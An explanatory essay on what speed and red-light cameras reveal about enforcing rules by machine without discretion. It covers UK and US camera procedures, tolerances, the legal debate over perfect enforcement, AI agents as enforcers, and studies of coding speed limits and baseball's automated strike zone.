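# What speed and red-light cameras show about applying rules to people by machine, without discretion

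## How a traffic camera turns a rule into a penalty

A traffic enforcement camera measures a vehicle's speed, or detects that it has crossed a stop line on red, and photographs it so that an authority can penalise the person responsible. This is called automated enforcement because a sensor detects the breach and a penalty follows with little or no human judgement in the individual case. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) reports that police forces in England and Wales, excluding London's Metropolitan Police, recorded 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024, and that cameras detected 98% of them. The Metropolitan Police, which uses a different recording system, counted another 491,828. Cameras have been enforcing traffic rules for decades, so they provide the longest record of what happens when a machine applies a rule to people and nobody decides whether to let a case go.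 AI systems now raise the same question for many other rules.

Discretion is an official's freedom to decide whether and how to apply a rule in a particular case, including the freedom to let the case go. An officer who stops a driver at 36 mph in a 30 mph zone has a good deal of discretion. Hatton's *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences* (2025), written for the National Police Chiefs' Council, lists the officer's choices, which range from words of advice to a course, a fine or a summons. A summons might be right even at a fairly low speed near a school at certain times of day, or in bad weather, while words of advice might be enough on a well-lit road outside term time.

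A speed limit is a rule in the lawyer's sense. It fixes in advance what drivers may not do, and 31 mph is over 30 whoever is at the wheel. A standard leaves that question to judgement in the case. Careless driving is a standard, because somebody has to decide how much care the road called for. Cameras have taken over the rules and left the standards mostly alone. In the Home Office figures they account for nearly all speeding cases and for 62% of offences in the group that covers traffic signs and signals. The 51,093 careless-driving cases came by other routes, such as officers at the roadside and evidence from members of the public. (Newer cameras that use AI to judge conduct inside the car are starting to blur this line.)

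### From the Gatsometer to today

The first devices came from Gatso, the Gatsonides family's Dutch company, which released a speed-measuring instrument called the Gatsometer in 1958 and a red-light camera in the mid-1960s, according to Issitt's *Traffic Enforcement Cameras* (2022). Britain's first Gatso, a red-light camera, was installed in 1988 at a Nottingham junction where a crash had killed three people, according to Country Life's *How did a car-mad racing driver come to invent the speed camera?* The Road Traffic Act 1991 made it easier to use automatic devices as evidence, and the country's first speed camera followed in 1992 at Twickenham Bridge in west London. *Safety Cameras in Great Britain* (2004) counts 30 speed cameras and 54 red-light cameras in 1994, and an estimated 5,000 cameras in total ten years later.

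New York City started the first American red-light camera programme in 1992, and about 40 US communities were using the cameras by July 2000 (Insurance Journal, 2000). Red-light programmes peaked around 2012 and had fallen 13%, to 469 communities, by January 2015, according to Claims Journal's *As Red-Light Cameras are Discontinued, Speed Cameras get Green Light* (2015). Smart Cities Dive gives 351 programmes for 2025. Speed cameras, meanwhile, spread from 137 communities in January 2015 to 222 in March 2024 (Zukowski, *Automated Traffic Enforcement is Growing*, 2024) and 342 in January 2026 (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *U.S. speed camera communities*, 2026). The Institute, a research body that insurers fund, is the source of all the counts from 2015 onward. It works from media reports, so it probably misses a few programmes that start or stop quietly.

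### One speeding case from start to finish

A car passes a fixed camera at 37 mph on a 30 mph road in England. The camera may measure the car's speed by radar, using the change in frequency of the waves the car reflects, or by timing the car between cables or wire loops in the road. Average-speed systems read the number plate at two points and divide the distance between them by the time taken.

The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) requires every automatic speed camera in Great Britain to measure the speed a second time by an independent method, for example from two photographs taken a known time apart. If the two results differ by more than 10%, the system must reject the case. Suppose a camera records a car at 37 mph, but photographs taken half a second apart show that it moved only 7 metres. That distance gives a speed of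 about 31 mph, so the system would have to reject the case.

The system then compares the speed with a threshold, and the threshold is higher than the legal limit. The margin between the two is the tolerance. British police guidelines put it at 10% of the limit plus 2 mph, so that on a 30 mph road action starts at 30 + 3 + 2 = 35. Hatton gives these figures for each limit:

| Speed limit (mph) | Limit plus allowance for device error | Action normally starts | Court summons from |
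|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 24 | 35 |
| 30 | 32 | 35 | 50 |
| 40 | 42 | 46 | 66 |
| 50 | 52 | 57 | 76 |
| 60 | 62 | 68 | 86 |
| 70 | 73 | 79 | 96 |

On the 30 mph road, 2 mph of the margin covers possible error in the device and the other 3 mph is leniency. Police may lawfully act at 32, and the guidance does not stop a force from prosecuting below 35. Drivers have worked out that the margin exists, so police seldom need to explain it. Hatton concedes that the published thresholds have created a "pseudo speed limit". Bangham, in *Road enforcement must be proportionate but the limit is the limit*, written when he was the national police lead on roads, also describes a public that feels entitled to the 10% plus 2.

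Other authorities have chosen differently. The Police Service of Northern Ireland (2025) refused a request to disclose its thresholds. New Zealand Police removed their threshold guidance in May 2021. In the United States, the usual margin is 4 to 11 mph above the limit, with the lower figures in school zones, according to the National Academies' *Automated Enforcement for Speeding and Red Light Running* (2012). Setting a tolerance is a form of discretion, but a senior official exercises it once, in advance, for every driver, whereas an officer at the roadside would decide car by car.

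At 37 mph the car is over the threshold, so the camera stores a photograph with the date, time, place and speed. It must immediately encrypt the file and attach an authentication code, a value computed from the data and a secret key, so that any later change can be detected. In an unattended system, the evidence ends up on a write-once disc or similar medium, which a person carries to a computer with no link to any public network. These measures are meant to leave a defence of tampering with "no credibility in the courts", according to the Home Office handbook.

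This stage includes human review, in which a person checks the machine's finding before the penalty goes out. An operator has to verify the record before it can leave that computer, and the software must let an officer consider extenuating circumstances and decide whether to prosecute. This seems to conflict with Hatton, who writes that cameras by their nature take no account of mitigating factors and that drivers may see this as unfair. Both can be right, because the reviewer may drop a case but has only the picture to go on, while an officer at the roadside can also see the driver and hear their explanation.

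The police then look up the number plate and send a Notice of Intended Prosecution to the car's registered keeper, who must say who was driving. They normally offer a driver caught at 37 mph a speed awareness course, unless the driver has taken one in the past three years. Otherwise the driver gets a fixed penalty of a fine and three points on the licence, and enough points lead to a ban. The guidelines provide for the course only below 43 mph, and for a summons from 50 mph. A driver who disputes the case can turn down the fixed penalty and ask for a court hearing.

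According to the Home Office, 54% of speeding cases in 2024 ended in retraining. Cameras can produce cases faster than courts and offices can deal with them, and police cancelled 490,272 motoring cases that year, about one in seven of the total outside London. Reasons included an unidentified driver, an emergency vehicle on duty, or a file that failed to reach court within six months.

### Owner or driver, civil or criminal

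The British system has to identify the driver because speeding there is a criminal offence and the points go on a person's licence. Many American programmes avoid this problem through owner liability, which holds the registered owner responsible whoever was driving, as parking tickets have always done. The National Academies guidelines explain how this changes the proof required. Under owner liability the offence is civil, so the authority has to show only that the breach was more likely than not, and a photograph of the rear plate is enough. If the driver is criminally liable, the authority must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and the camera must photograph the driver's face. The photograph has to be taken through an angled windscreen, perhaps behind glare or a sun visor, and even a sharp one may not be enough to distinguish two siblings.

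Owner liability therefore penalises a larger share of violations, and the guidelines suggest lower fines for it. It is also much easier to automate, because a computer can match a plate to an address without anyone having to identify the driver. However, some owners pay fines for violations that somebody else committed. California's speed cameras lead only to civil penalties, through a process that includes a notice, an initial review, an administrative hearing and an appeal (California Legislature, 2025).

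### The red-light camera

In Britain, a red-light camera may operate only after it has detected an amber light, a red light and a vehicle over the stop line. It takes at least two pictures. One has to show the vehicle straddling the line, and another should show it far enough into the junction to make clear that the driver meant to carry on. In the United States, the first picture should instead show the vehicle still short of the line.

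Many programmes add a grace period, a short time after the light turns red in which the camera ignores a crossing. The National Academies recommend at least 0.1 seconds, because the public will not see anything shorter as grace. A car at 30 mph travels only about 1.3 metres in that time.

The length of the yellow light matters much more. Loma Linda, California, lengthened its yellows by one second, and violations by drivers going straight through fell by 92%, according to Issitt. Most of the earlier violators had presumably run the red by a fraction of a second, so whether they broke the rule depended on how long a traffic engineer had set the yellow to last.

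A driver may also cross on red lawfully to make room for an ambulance, follow a funeral procession where state law allows it, or obey a police officer who waves traffic on. The US guidelines recommend that the law list such exceptions. A person then has to spot them in the pictures or hear about them from the driver.

### Who vouches for the machine

A court will accept a camera's reading largely because of type approval, the official certification that a model is accurate enough for its readings to support a penalty. In Britain, an independent laboratory tests production models at the manufacturer's expense. An approved device may not overstate a speed by more than 2 mph, or by more than 3% above 66 mph. Once the government has approved a model, the manufacturer may not change any part of it, including the software, without permission. A court can then accept an approved device's automatic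 record without a second witness.

Approval covers the camera model, but each individual camera is also calibrated every year against instruments whose accuracy traces back to national standards. The rules allow the manufacturer to do this calibration itself. Jenoptik's *Certificate of Calibration* (2024), for example, certifies one of the company's own cameras, a combined speed and red-light camera at a road junction in Devon. Independent testing is stronger before a model first goes on sale than afterwards.

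In the United States, the private companies that build the cameras may also process images and answer drivers' queries, and how they are paid has been controversial. Issitt reports that Redflex and Gatso have taken a percentage of the fines, and that when Loma Linda's council tried to remove its cameras in 2010, Redflex told it that leaving the contract early would cost $534,558. The National Academies advise a flat fee, because a firm paid per ticket may find a way to have more tickets issued. They admit that a flat fee gives the firm little reason to do good work, and suggest offsetting this with penalties in the contract.

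### Three stages, and the people still in them

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, divide the work of enforcing a law into three stages, each of which a machine can take over separately. Surveillance covers everything up to the finding that somebody may have broken the law, which in the 37 mph case means the speed reading, the comparison with the threshold and the photograph. Analysis identifies the suspect and settles guilt and sentence, and here it includes the plate lookup, the operator's review and any court hearing. Action carries out the sentence, in this case by delivering and collecting the penalty. They describe how a red-light system could complete all three stages without a person. The camera takes the photograph, a computer finds the owner's address, and a printer produces the ticket for posting. They think some human inefficiency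 is worth keeping, which is part of a wider dispute over discretion.

Most camera programmes are far from fully automatic. Surveillance is almost wholly automated, but people decide where to put the cameras. The National Academies recommend choosing sites from crash records and then sending a team to look at each one, in case a hidden sign or a badly timed signal is the real cause of the violations. People also set the tolerance and the grace period, and approve each citation. Under the guidelines, they should check the daily totals too, since a sudden jump may mean that a hedge has grown over the speed limit sign. A busy office can follow these recommendations badly. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a system in which an official gives each case "only a cursory inspection".

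Decisions about a camera's site and tolerance apply to all drivers. Someone considers the merits of an individual driver's case at only two points, when the reviewer looks at the picture and when a court or hearing officer takes a challenge. Only 12% of the motoring offences that police outside London recorded in 2024 led to court action, including cases where the driver never answered the letter.

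## Legal theory: the case for and against enforcement without discretion

Cameras leave little room for anyone to weigh an individual driver's case. Whether that is a loss depends on how officials use discretion, and legal scholars disagree about that. Both sides often argue from the extreme case of perfect enforcement, in which an authority detects and penalises every breach of a rule. No camera programme comes close, but many of the arguments apply in a weaker form to any system that catches far more people than officers could.

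### The case for taking the choice away from officers

*Discretionless Policing* (Joh, 2007) proposes automation as a remedy for abusive traffic stops. Police cannot enforce every law against everybody, so they have to choose. American traffic law covers broken taillights and missed turn signals as well as speeding, so an officer can find a lawful reason to stop almost anyone. Some officers use this power for pretext stops, in which a minor traffic offence is the excuse to look for drugs or guns. Lawsuits and social research suggest that police stop Black and Latino drivers out of proportion to their numbers, and other research that Joh cites finds that minority drivers do not break traffic laws significantly more often than white drivers.

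Joh then argues that the other remedies have failed. In *Whren v. United States*, plainclothes vice officers in Washington stopped two Black men, supposedly for an unsignalled turn and an unreasonable speed, and arrested them on drug charges. Their department barred plainclothes officers from making ordinary traffic stops. The Supreme Court upheld the stop anyway, because the traffic offence gave the officers lawful grounds for it, whatever their real motive. Political pressure has led police forces to collect data on race and to condemn profiling, but Joh sees little sign that this has changed what officers do on the street.

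Automation avoids the problem because a penalty no longer requires a stop. Joh envisions a more ambitious system than roadside cameras, in which a radio unit in each car would report its speed and other violations to receivers in the road, and the ticket would come by post. She finds that this could replace stops for nearly all the reasons American police most often give. In 2002, they stopped nine million drivers for speeding alone. Without a stop, there is no search or roadside arrest, and the driver does not face an armed officer. Police who suspected Whren of a drug offence would have needed evidence about drugs to stop him.

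Joh acknowledges that the argument works only if the police give up the stops that the machine replaces. A city that installs cameras but keeps the same patrols will have both camera tickets and pretextual stops. She also concedes that officers may find other excuses to stop people.

The rest of the case applies to officials in general. Rules published in advance tell people where they stand. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe this as the reasoning behind continental European administrative law, which relies on general rules to protect citizens from arbitrary official action. Human decisions can be affected by irrelevant events that would not change a speed camera's reading. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019), a critic of automated law, cites a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after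 a prominent college football team in their state had unexpectedly lost.

Defenders of automation also argue that it deters speeding more effectively. Suppose one authority catches one speeding driver in a thousand and fines them £1,000, while another catches one in ten and fines them £10. The average fine per speeding driver is £1 in both places, but defenders expect the second authority to have slower traffic, because people respond more to a likely penalty than to a large one. Joh cites interviews in which frequent traffic offenders often justified themselves by the low risk of getting caught. If the defenders are right, cameras allow an authority to make roads safer with smaller fines for the drivers it catches.

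### The case against: leniency, necessity and reform

Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers set limits and penalties expecting most breaches to go unpunished, because enforcement took time and money. Automated enforcement needs little of either, so the same law now produces far more punishment than lawmakers intended. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets for a one-hour commute, on a route that never had more than two police cars.

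Hartzog and colleagues say only that the people who drafted the laws "likely" assumed this leniency. For speed limits, there is some better evidence. *Ideal enforcement*, an essay on automation in traffic law, notes that officials set many American limits at a level they expect 15% of drivers to exceed. Perfect enforcement of such a limit would penalise about one driver in seven for behaviour that officials expected when they set the limit.

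The same essay raises the problem of how to count offences, which hardly comes up when an officer enforces the limit. If someone speeds for two stretches of 20 minutes within an hour, that could count as one offence, two, or forty. A roadside stop settles the matter by ending the journey, but continuous monitoring by machine requires a definition of a single offence. Joh describes a car-rental company that tracked its cars by satellite and charged customers $150 for each "occurrence" of driving above 79 mph for two minutes or longer. That wording leaves it unclear whether 20 minutes at 80 mph is one occurrence or ten, a difference of $1,350.

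The argument from leniency is a good reason to rewrite penalties before automating them, but it justifies letting offenders escape only where lawmakers will not rewrite the penalties. If a legislature chose a £100 fine because it expected police to catch one offender in a hundred, a system that catches everyone makes speeding a hundred times more expensive on average. The legislature can correct this by cutting the fine to £1. Penalty points are harder to scale down, since a driver who did 36 mph in a 30 mph zone every morning could lose their licence within a week or so, but a legislature could still limit how many points a driver can collect in a month.

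A second objection is that some breaches are justified. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) gives the examples of a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters an embargoed port in a storm. Normally a prosecutor drops such a case, or the defendant pleads necessity, a defence for people who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. *Ideal enforcement* adds less dramatic cases, such as a driver who crosses a double yellow line to give a cyclist more room. No list of exceptions will cover every such case, and Rich points out that every exception invites abuse.

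Rich also argues that people sometimes have to break a law to change it. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after Richard and Mildred Loving challenged their convictions, and it struck down a Texas ban on gay sex after two men challenged theirs. Schneier (2013), in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, gives marijuana and same-sex marriage as examples of slower social change. He argues that it's hard to see how voters could have decided that marijuana should be legal if nobody had ever used it. Calo (2010), in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, recalls Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which was close to repeal by 1931 after a historic enforcement effort had failed to stop people drinking.

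These points are weaker against cameras than they look, because Rich is writing about technology that makes an offence physically impossible, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, treats prevention, surveillance and correction as kinds of perfect enforcement, and Rich criticises her for failing to consider them separately. The injured passenger may die if the car cannot exceed the limit, whereas a driver caught by a camera gets a letter, which they can contest once the passenger is safe. The Lovings could bring their case because Virginia had convicted them, and a state that punished every breach would have more test cases, so long as people went on breaking the law.

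That last condition restores some of the reform argument's force. If the certainty of punishment deters as well as its defenders believe, people will stop breaking the law, leaving no defendants and no experience of the forbidden conduct to learn from. Something like this could happen even with speed limits. Where engineers set a limit by measuring how fast people drive, their measurements can't show that the old limit was too low if everyone obeys it.

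Thomas (2024) argues that the state would have some obligation not to enforce its own law even if resources were unlimited and the laws were just. Stronger reasons can override this obligation. He aims only to show that enforcement has some outer limit, which leaves open whether speed cameras are anywhere near it.

### Does the conservation principle hold up?

Hartzog and colleagues would allow automation under a conservation principle, under which an authority that automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action) should preserve or add a proportionate amount of inefficiency and indeterminacy at another. Inefficiency means the time and money spent on each case. Indeterminacy means that the recorded data alone do not determine the outcome. A person may notice that something is missing from the data, whereas a program always gives the same answer to the same input. Under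 this principle, a person should review what cameras flag, and if the penalty is automatic, a person should hear the appeal. Inefficiency can also come from legal limits on what a machine may collect and from countermeasures, the steps people take to avoid detection, some of which Hartzog and colleagues think the law should leave available.

Their worked example is a red-light programme in Modesto, California. The camera company Redflex sent a police officer, Steve Silva, about 40 possible violations each morning. Silva spent a few hours reviewing them and rejected about 20%, or eight a day. He told the journalist Cyrus Farivar that he threw out a case if he could not identify the driver, the picture was poor, a large vehicle hid the line, or it was "just real close".

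This shows that human review is worth having, at least when the reviewer is as careful as Silva said he was. It is less clear that it shows the value of inefficiency. Most of his reasons concern the quality of the evidence, so he was catching the machine's mistakes. A faster reviewer who caught the same eight cases would have been just as good for the drivers. Only the "real close" cases involve leniency, and a grace period gives the same leniency to everyone, regardless of who reviews the case.

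The second example is an Iowa City ordinance that bars automatic traffic surveillance unless an officer is present, sees the violation and issues the ticket on the spot. Hartzog and colleagues see this as putting the principle into practice, but it also brings back everything Joh wanted to remove, including the encounter and the officer's choice of whom to stop. Hartzog and colleagues admit that a conservation approach will often preserve police discretion along with its known problems, and they tell anyone applying it to keep in mind the advantages of removing discretion.

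The principle is also hard to apply "in proportion", because nobody has a unit for indeterminacy and a city could not work out how much was required. Countermeasures help the drivers who are best at hiding a number plate, whether or not they have a good excuse. Human review may protect drivers less than the principle requires, since Hartzog and colleagues themselves warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction. Review may also get worse over time. Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, warns that police may lose skills and knowledge once machines take over the work.

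The red-light example, then, mostly supports better rules: a sensible grace period, a clear standard for photographs, and fines that suit near-certain detection. *Ideal enforcement* takes a similar view. It distinguishes perfect enforcement from ideal enforcement, which is the amount that is best for society, and its principles include attention to upstream decisions such as road design. But better rules cannot deal with a case that nobody foresaw. A driver in that situation needs a person with the authority to drop the penalty, and that person does not have to be slow.

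Another argument for deliberate inefficiency is that it restrains the authority. If each ticket takes an officer's time, a city has to decide which violations are worth pursuing, and it has less reason to add cameras for the revenue. A legal cap on cameras or revenue would restrain the city more predictably, but where a legislature will not pass one, some inefficiency is a reasonable second best.

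### From the street official to the system designer

Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion to the people who build the software, rather than removing it as both sides have so far assumed. They begin with the street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens directly and has real freedom in applying the rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case, but through fixed forms and decision trees on a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides nearly all cases, and the analysts and designers who built it hold the power. Bovens and Zouridis use two Dutch examples, student grants and the enforcement of traffic rules.

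Before the student grants office used computers, its officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could also decide that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Computers came in from the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps around it, and officials had less room for judgement as computers took over more of the work.

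Bovens and Zouridis think that technology has brought the application of the law close to perfection, and they count this as a gain for legality. They worry about the discretion of system designers and the treatment of difficult cases. Over the twentieth century, legislatures, superiors and courts developed ways to control street-level officials, such as requiring a manager to countersign a decision and allowing citizens to appeal against it. Those controls apply to individual decisions, but a designer decides what will count as a breach in every case, possibly years before anyone receives a penalty.

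With a camera, the person who chooses the tolerance or the length of the yellow light exercises the discretion. A bad choice wrongs every driver who passes, rather than only those whom an officer with poor judgement stops. But a setting is a single decision that somebody can inspect and correct, which is hardly possible with thousands of private judgements at the roadside. This advantage depends on the setting being public, and some police forces keep their thresholds secret.

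Pasquale imagines a red-light fine that the driver cannot appeal and that the system takes straight from their bank account. No official's bias affects the case, but in his view the people who wrote the code are still responsible for it. He therefore wants the law to attribute each automated judgement to a particular person who has to explain it. He is less strict about some decisions, and is happy for a chatbot to issue fishing licences.

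### AI agents

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) extends the fear of perfect enforcement to AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. Such agents could monitor CCTV and other data, detect traffic violations and issue citations. Working at superhuman speed and scale, they could penalise even the most minor breaches of many laws. Kolt's main concern is a new one, that this would crush civil disobedience. People who wanted to challenge a law might face penalties before they could get a hearing.

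Kolt also expects that agents may in time decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. This would be close to the opposite of perfect enforcement, because it would restore street-level discretion and give it to a machine. A speed camera cannot decide to overlook one driver and pursue another, so the camera record is better evidence about the dangers of perfect enforcement than about those of machine discretion. Kolt adds that a company or an authoritarian government in control of the agents could direct them to enforce the law selectively, and that agents built on the same few underlying models may share the same biases. The model's developer would then be what Bovens and Zouridis call the system designer, and its choices would affect many agencies at once.

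AI might also address the complaint that rules are too rigid. Schneier and Penney (2023), in *AI and Microdirectives*, discuss an idea from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in which a computer sends each person a specific instruction for their situation. A driver's speed limit could depend on the road, the weather and whether a passenger was injured. Each instruction would be as definite as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. Schneier and Penney think such a system would be a disaster for freedom, because nobody could understand or contest so many instructions, and because personal legal commands make people afraid to speak and act. Their objection does not apply to a 30 mph sign, which everyone can read and dispute.

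### What each side predicts

Much of this dispute is about facts, and decades of camera use should have produced some relevant evidence. The reform argument is the hardest to test, since few people speed as a protest. It is easier to test whether people accept automated enforcement. The criminologist Ronald Clarke, whom Joh quotes, suspected that automatic devices offend a sense of fair play, because people want "a sporting chance" of getting away with everyday offences. Research on procedural justice suggests a different source of resentment. It finds that people care more about whether an authority treated them fairly than about whether they won, and that those who feel unfairly treated become less willing to obey the law in general.

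The table sets out what each side should expect to find. Some entries extend the arguments a little further than their authors took them.

| | If the case for automation is right | If the case against is right |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Speeding falls when detection becomes likely, even with small fines, and stays low while the cameras run. Higher fines alone do much less. | Drivers slow down at the camera and speed up after it, learn the tolerance, or hide their plates. |
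| Penalties | Lawmakers lower fines or adjust thresholds when they automate a rule. | Penalties stay at the level that suited occasional enforcement, and ordinary drivers accumulate them. |
| Error | Machines make fewer mistakes than officers, and reviewers catch most of those. | One bad setting produces thousands of wrong penalties, and reviewers approve them. |
| Fairness | Each group's share of penalties matches its share of violations, and racial gaps are smaller than in police stops. | Gaps persist through the choice of camera sites and through fines that weigh most on poor drivers. |
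| Acceptance | People accept cameras because they treat everyone alike. | People resent a penalty that nobody with discretion considered, even when the reading was correct. |

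## Experiments: what happens when programmers and AI models apply simple rules

People arguing over perfect enforcement often assume that a machine can apply a clear rule exactly as written. Bovens and Zouridis pointed out that system designers make many of the decisions, so two designers might apply the same rule differently. Later studies give some idea of how much they might differ, using speed limits, baseball's strike zone, a bankruptcy statute and a manual of legal citation.

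### Fifty-two programs for one drive

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate speed-limit enforcement. The same four academics later proposed the conservation principle. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task.

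The researchers took about an hour of speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. They built a second file by hand, with realistic speed limits for the route. Each student worked alone on a program that compared the two files, counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

One group of students had to implement "the letter of the law". Others worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy and which the researchers also explained aloud. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report of the talk at which Hartzog and Conti presented the results, describes the programmers' main choice as whether to follow the letter of the law and penalise every violation, or follow its intent and tolerate minor ones.

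All the programs used the same speeds and limits, but they issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs by students who followed the letter of the law tended to issue far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers allow drivers 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they act. Hartzog told Ars Technica that turning a simple law into code was "significantly more complicated than one thought".

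A small example shows how the totals could differ so much. Suppose a car spends a minute at 45 mph on a 30 mph road and reports its speed once a second, giving 60 readings over the limit. At £100 a ticket, a program that treats each reading as an offence issues 60 tickets totalling £6,000, while one that treats the whole run as a single offence issues one ticket for £100. If an engineer had chosen, for technical reasons, a sensor that reported ten times a second, the first program would issue 600 tickets totalling £60,000 for the same minute of driving.

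Counting each unbroken run over the limit as one offence can produce many tickets for a driver who is trying to keep to the limit. Suppose a second car's readings alternate between 31 and 30 mph for a minute. It is over the limit in 30 readings, and each is a separate run. The table shows how many tickets each car would get under four ways of counting.

| How the program counts | A minute at 45 mph | A minute alternating between 31 and 30 mph |
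|---|---|---|
| Each reading over the limit is an offence | 60 | 30 |
| Each unbroken run over the limit is an offence | 1 | 30 |
| The same, but runs less than 10 seconds apart count as one | 1 | 1 |
| Each unbroken run at 35 mph or more is an offence | 1 | 0 |

Under the second method, the driver who strayed 1 mph over the limit gets thirty times as many tickets as the one who drove 15 mph over it. A programmer who tested the code only on a car moving at a steady speed would not notice this.

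*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that hills pushed the car in the experiment over the speed limit even with the cruise control set at the limit. Drivers can't hold a speed exactly, which is a reason to allow a tolerance that is separate from camera error or leniency.

Speeding should also be one of the easiest offences to automate, because it is a strict liability offence. A court does not ask whether drivers meant to speed or knew they were speeding, so the programs never had to determine anyone's state of mind. The researchers doubted whether laws that depend on blame could be automated at all. Practical Ethics distinguishes between a program that gets a fact wrong and one that leaves out discretion people might want to keep. Nobody in this experiment disputed the facts, so the number of tickets varied because of the programmers'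 own interpretations.

When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said yes, on condition that she could build in a secret exemption for herself. These answers are perhaps not very damning, because the task was to count violations, and a student who had done that faithfully might still think the resulting penalties were absurd.

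The result applies less to roadside cameras than to systems that track a car continuously, like the radio units Joh proposed. A fixed camera checks a passing car once, so it is unlikely to record one stretch of speeding as 60 offences. Hatton's thresholds also set the tolerance before any British case begins. The programmers were students with no legal training, and a professional team could have asked its client how to count offences.

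However, a real city would run one program instead of 52. Its drivers would all get tickets on the same basis, so the system would look consistent. They could not know that another programmer, given the same law, would have let them all off.

The researchers therefore warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because details that seem minor need to be decided by someone with the authority to make rules. They suggested creating a body to set standards for automated enforcement, and wanted the code to be open to inspection. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the session, pointed out that this already happens without much notice. Tax preparation software such as TurboTax contains many judgements about what the law means, and the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question, according to Robohub.

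### Seven years to automate the strike zone

Major League Baseball writes its own rules, so it had the authority to automate them, but automating one still took seven years. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied the process in *Inside Baseball*. They interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans, attended games and umpire training camps, and read the league's documents.

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball towards a batter, who tries to hit it. If the batter does not swing, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above a plate on the ground. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter. Otherwise it is a ball, which counts against the pitcher.

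Major League Baseball began testing its Automated Ball-Strike System in 2019. The league adopted the current version, which tracks the ball with 12 high-speed cameras, for every regular-season game in 2026. The rulebook defines the strike zone in some detail, but the system enforces a different one.

| | Zone in the rulebook | Zone the system enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batting stance | 53.5% of the batter's standing height |
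| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of the batter's standing height |
| Shape | A box over the whole plate | A flat plane across the middle of the plate |

The first reason for the difference was technical. The rulebook zone depends on how the batter stands, so it shrinks when the batter crouches. The league tried a version based on stance in 2023, but the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, and officials worried that the data might be unreliable. The league went back to basing the zone on standing height, which doesn't change from pitch to pitch.

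They then had to choose the percentages. Over the years they set the top of the zone between 51% and 56% of the batter's height. For a batter 6 feet tall, the difference is 3.6 inches, more than the width of the ball. The league wanted a more exciting game, with fewer strikeouts and more balls in play. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but also increased walks, in which the batter goes to first base without hitting the ball. The final setting lowered the strikeout rate slightly.

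The third change replaced the box with a plane at the front of the plate because of curveballs, which drop sharply as they reach the plate. Under the rulebook, a curveball that clips any part of the box is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. They told the league that nobody would believe the call if they called such pitches strikes. The first system followed the rulebook, and players found its zone "uncomfortable". The league later moved the plane from the front of the plate to the middle so that fewer of these pitches would be called strikes.

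A programmer who coded the written rule perfectly would therefore have built a system that players and umpires considered wrong. Similarly, many drivers treat the speed at which police start writing tickets as the real limit. Software that follows the written rule exactly but ignores established practice changes the rule people live under.

Wang and colleagues conclude that we should treat an enforcement system as the rule itself rather than an approximation of it, and study how people experience the system. This makes sense for baseball, where the same organisation controls the rulebook and the machine, but is less convincing for public law. A police contractor has no right to redefine an offence, even if most drivers prefer the new definition. If an authority wants to enforce something other than the written rule, it should change the text or at least publish the difference.

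People's experience of a system may also be a poor guide to its accuracy. One fan thought the league's system was "99% accurate", although the league had published no performance figures. The fans' confidence came largely from a ten-second animation that shows the simulated path of the ball from several angles and ends with a close-up. The researchers studied only eleven fans, whom they found through their own social networks, so we can't conclude much about the public. But a sharp picture could plausibly persuade people that a measurement is right, in traffic enforcement as well as in sport.

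The league also had to decide how much of the umpire's job to give to the machine. It tested full automation, in which the system made every call and passed it to the umpire through an earpiece. It also tested a challenge system, in which the umpire calls every pitch and a team can have the machine check a call. A team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice. In the league's 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone, and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%.

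They gave these answers even though umpires get some calls wrong. A popular website that scores umpires put their individual accuracy at between 91% and 96% in 2025. Wang and colleagues think gamesmanship is part of the explanation. Catchers, who receive the pitches, use small body movements to make a doubtful pitch look like a strike, and many people in baseball admire this as an art. Full automation would make the skill useless, while the challenge system preserves it and adds another, judging when to challenge.

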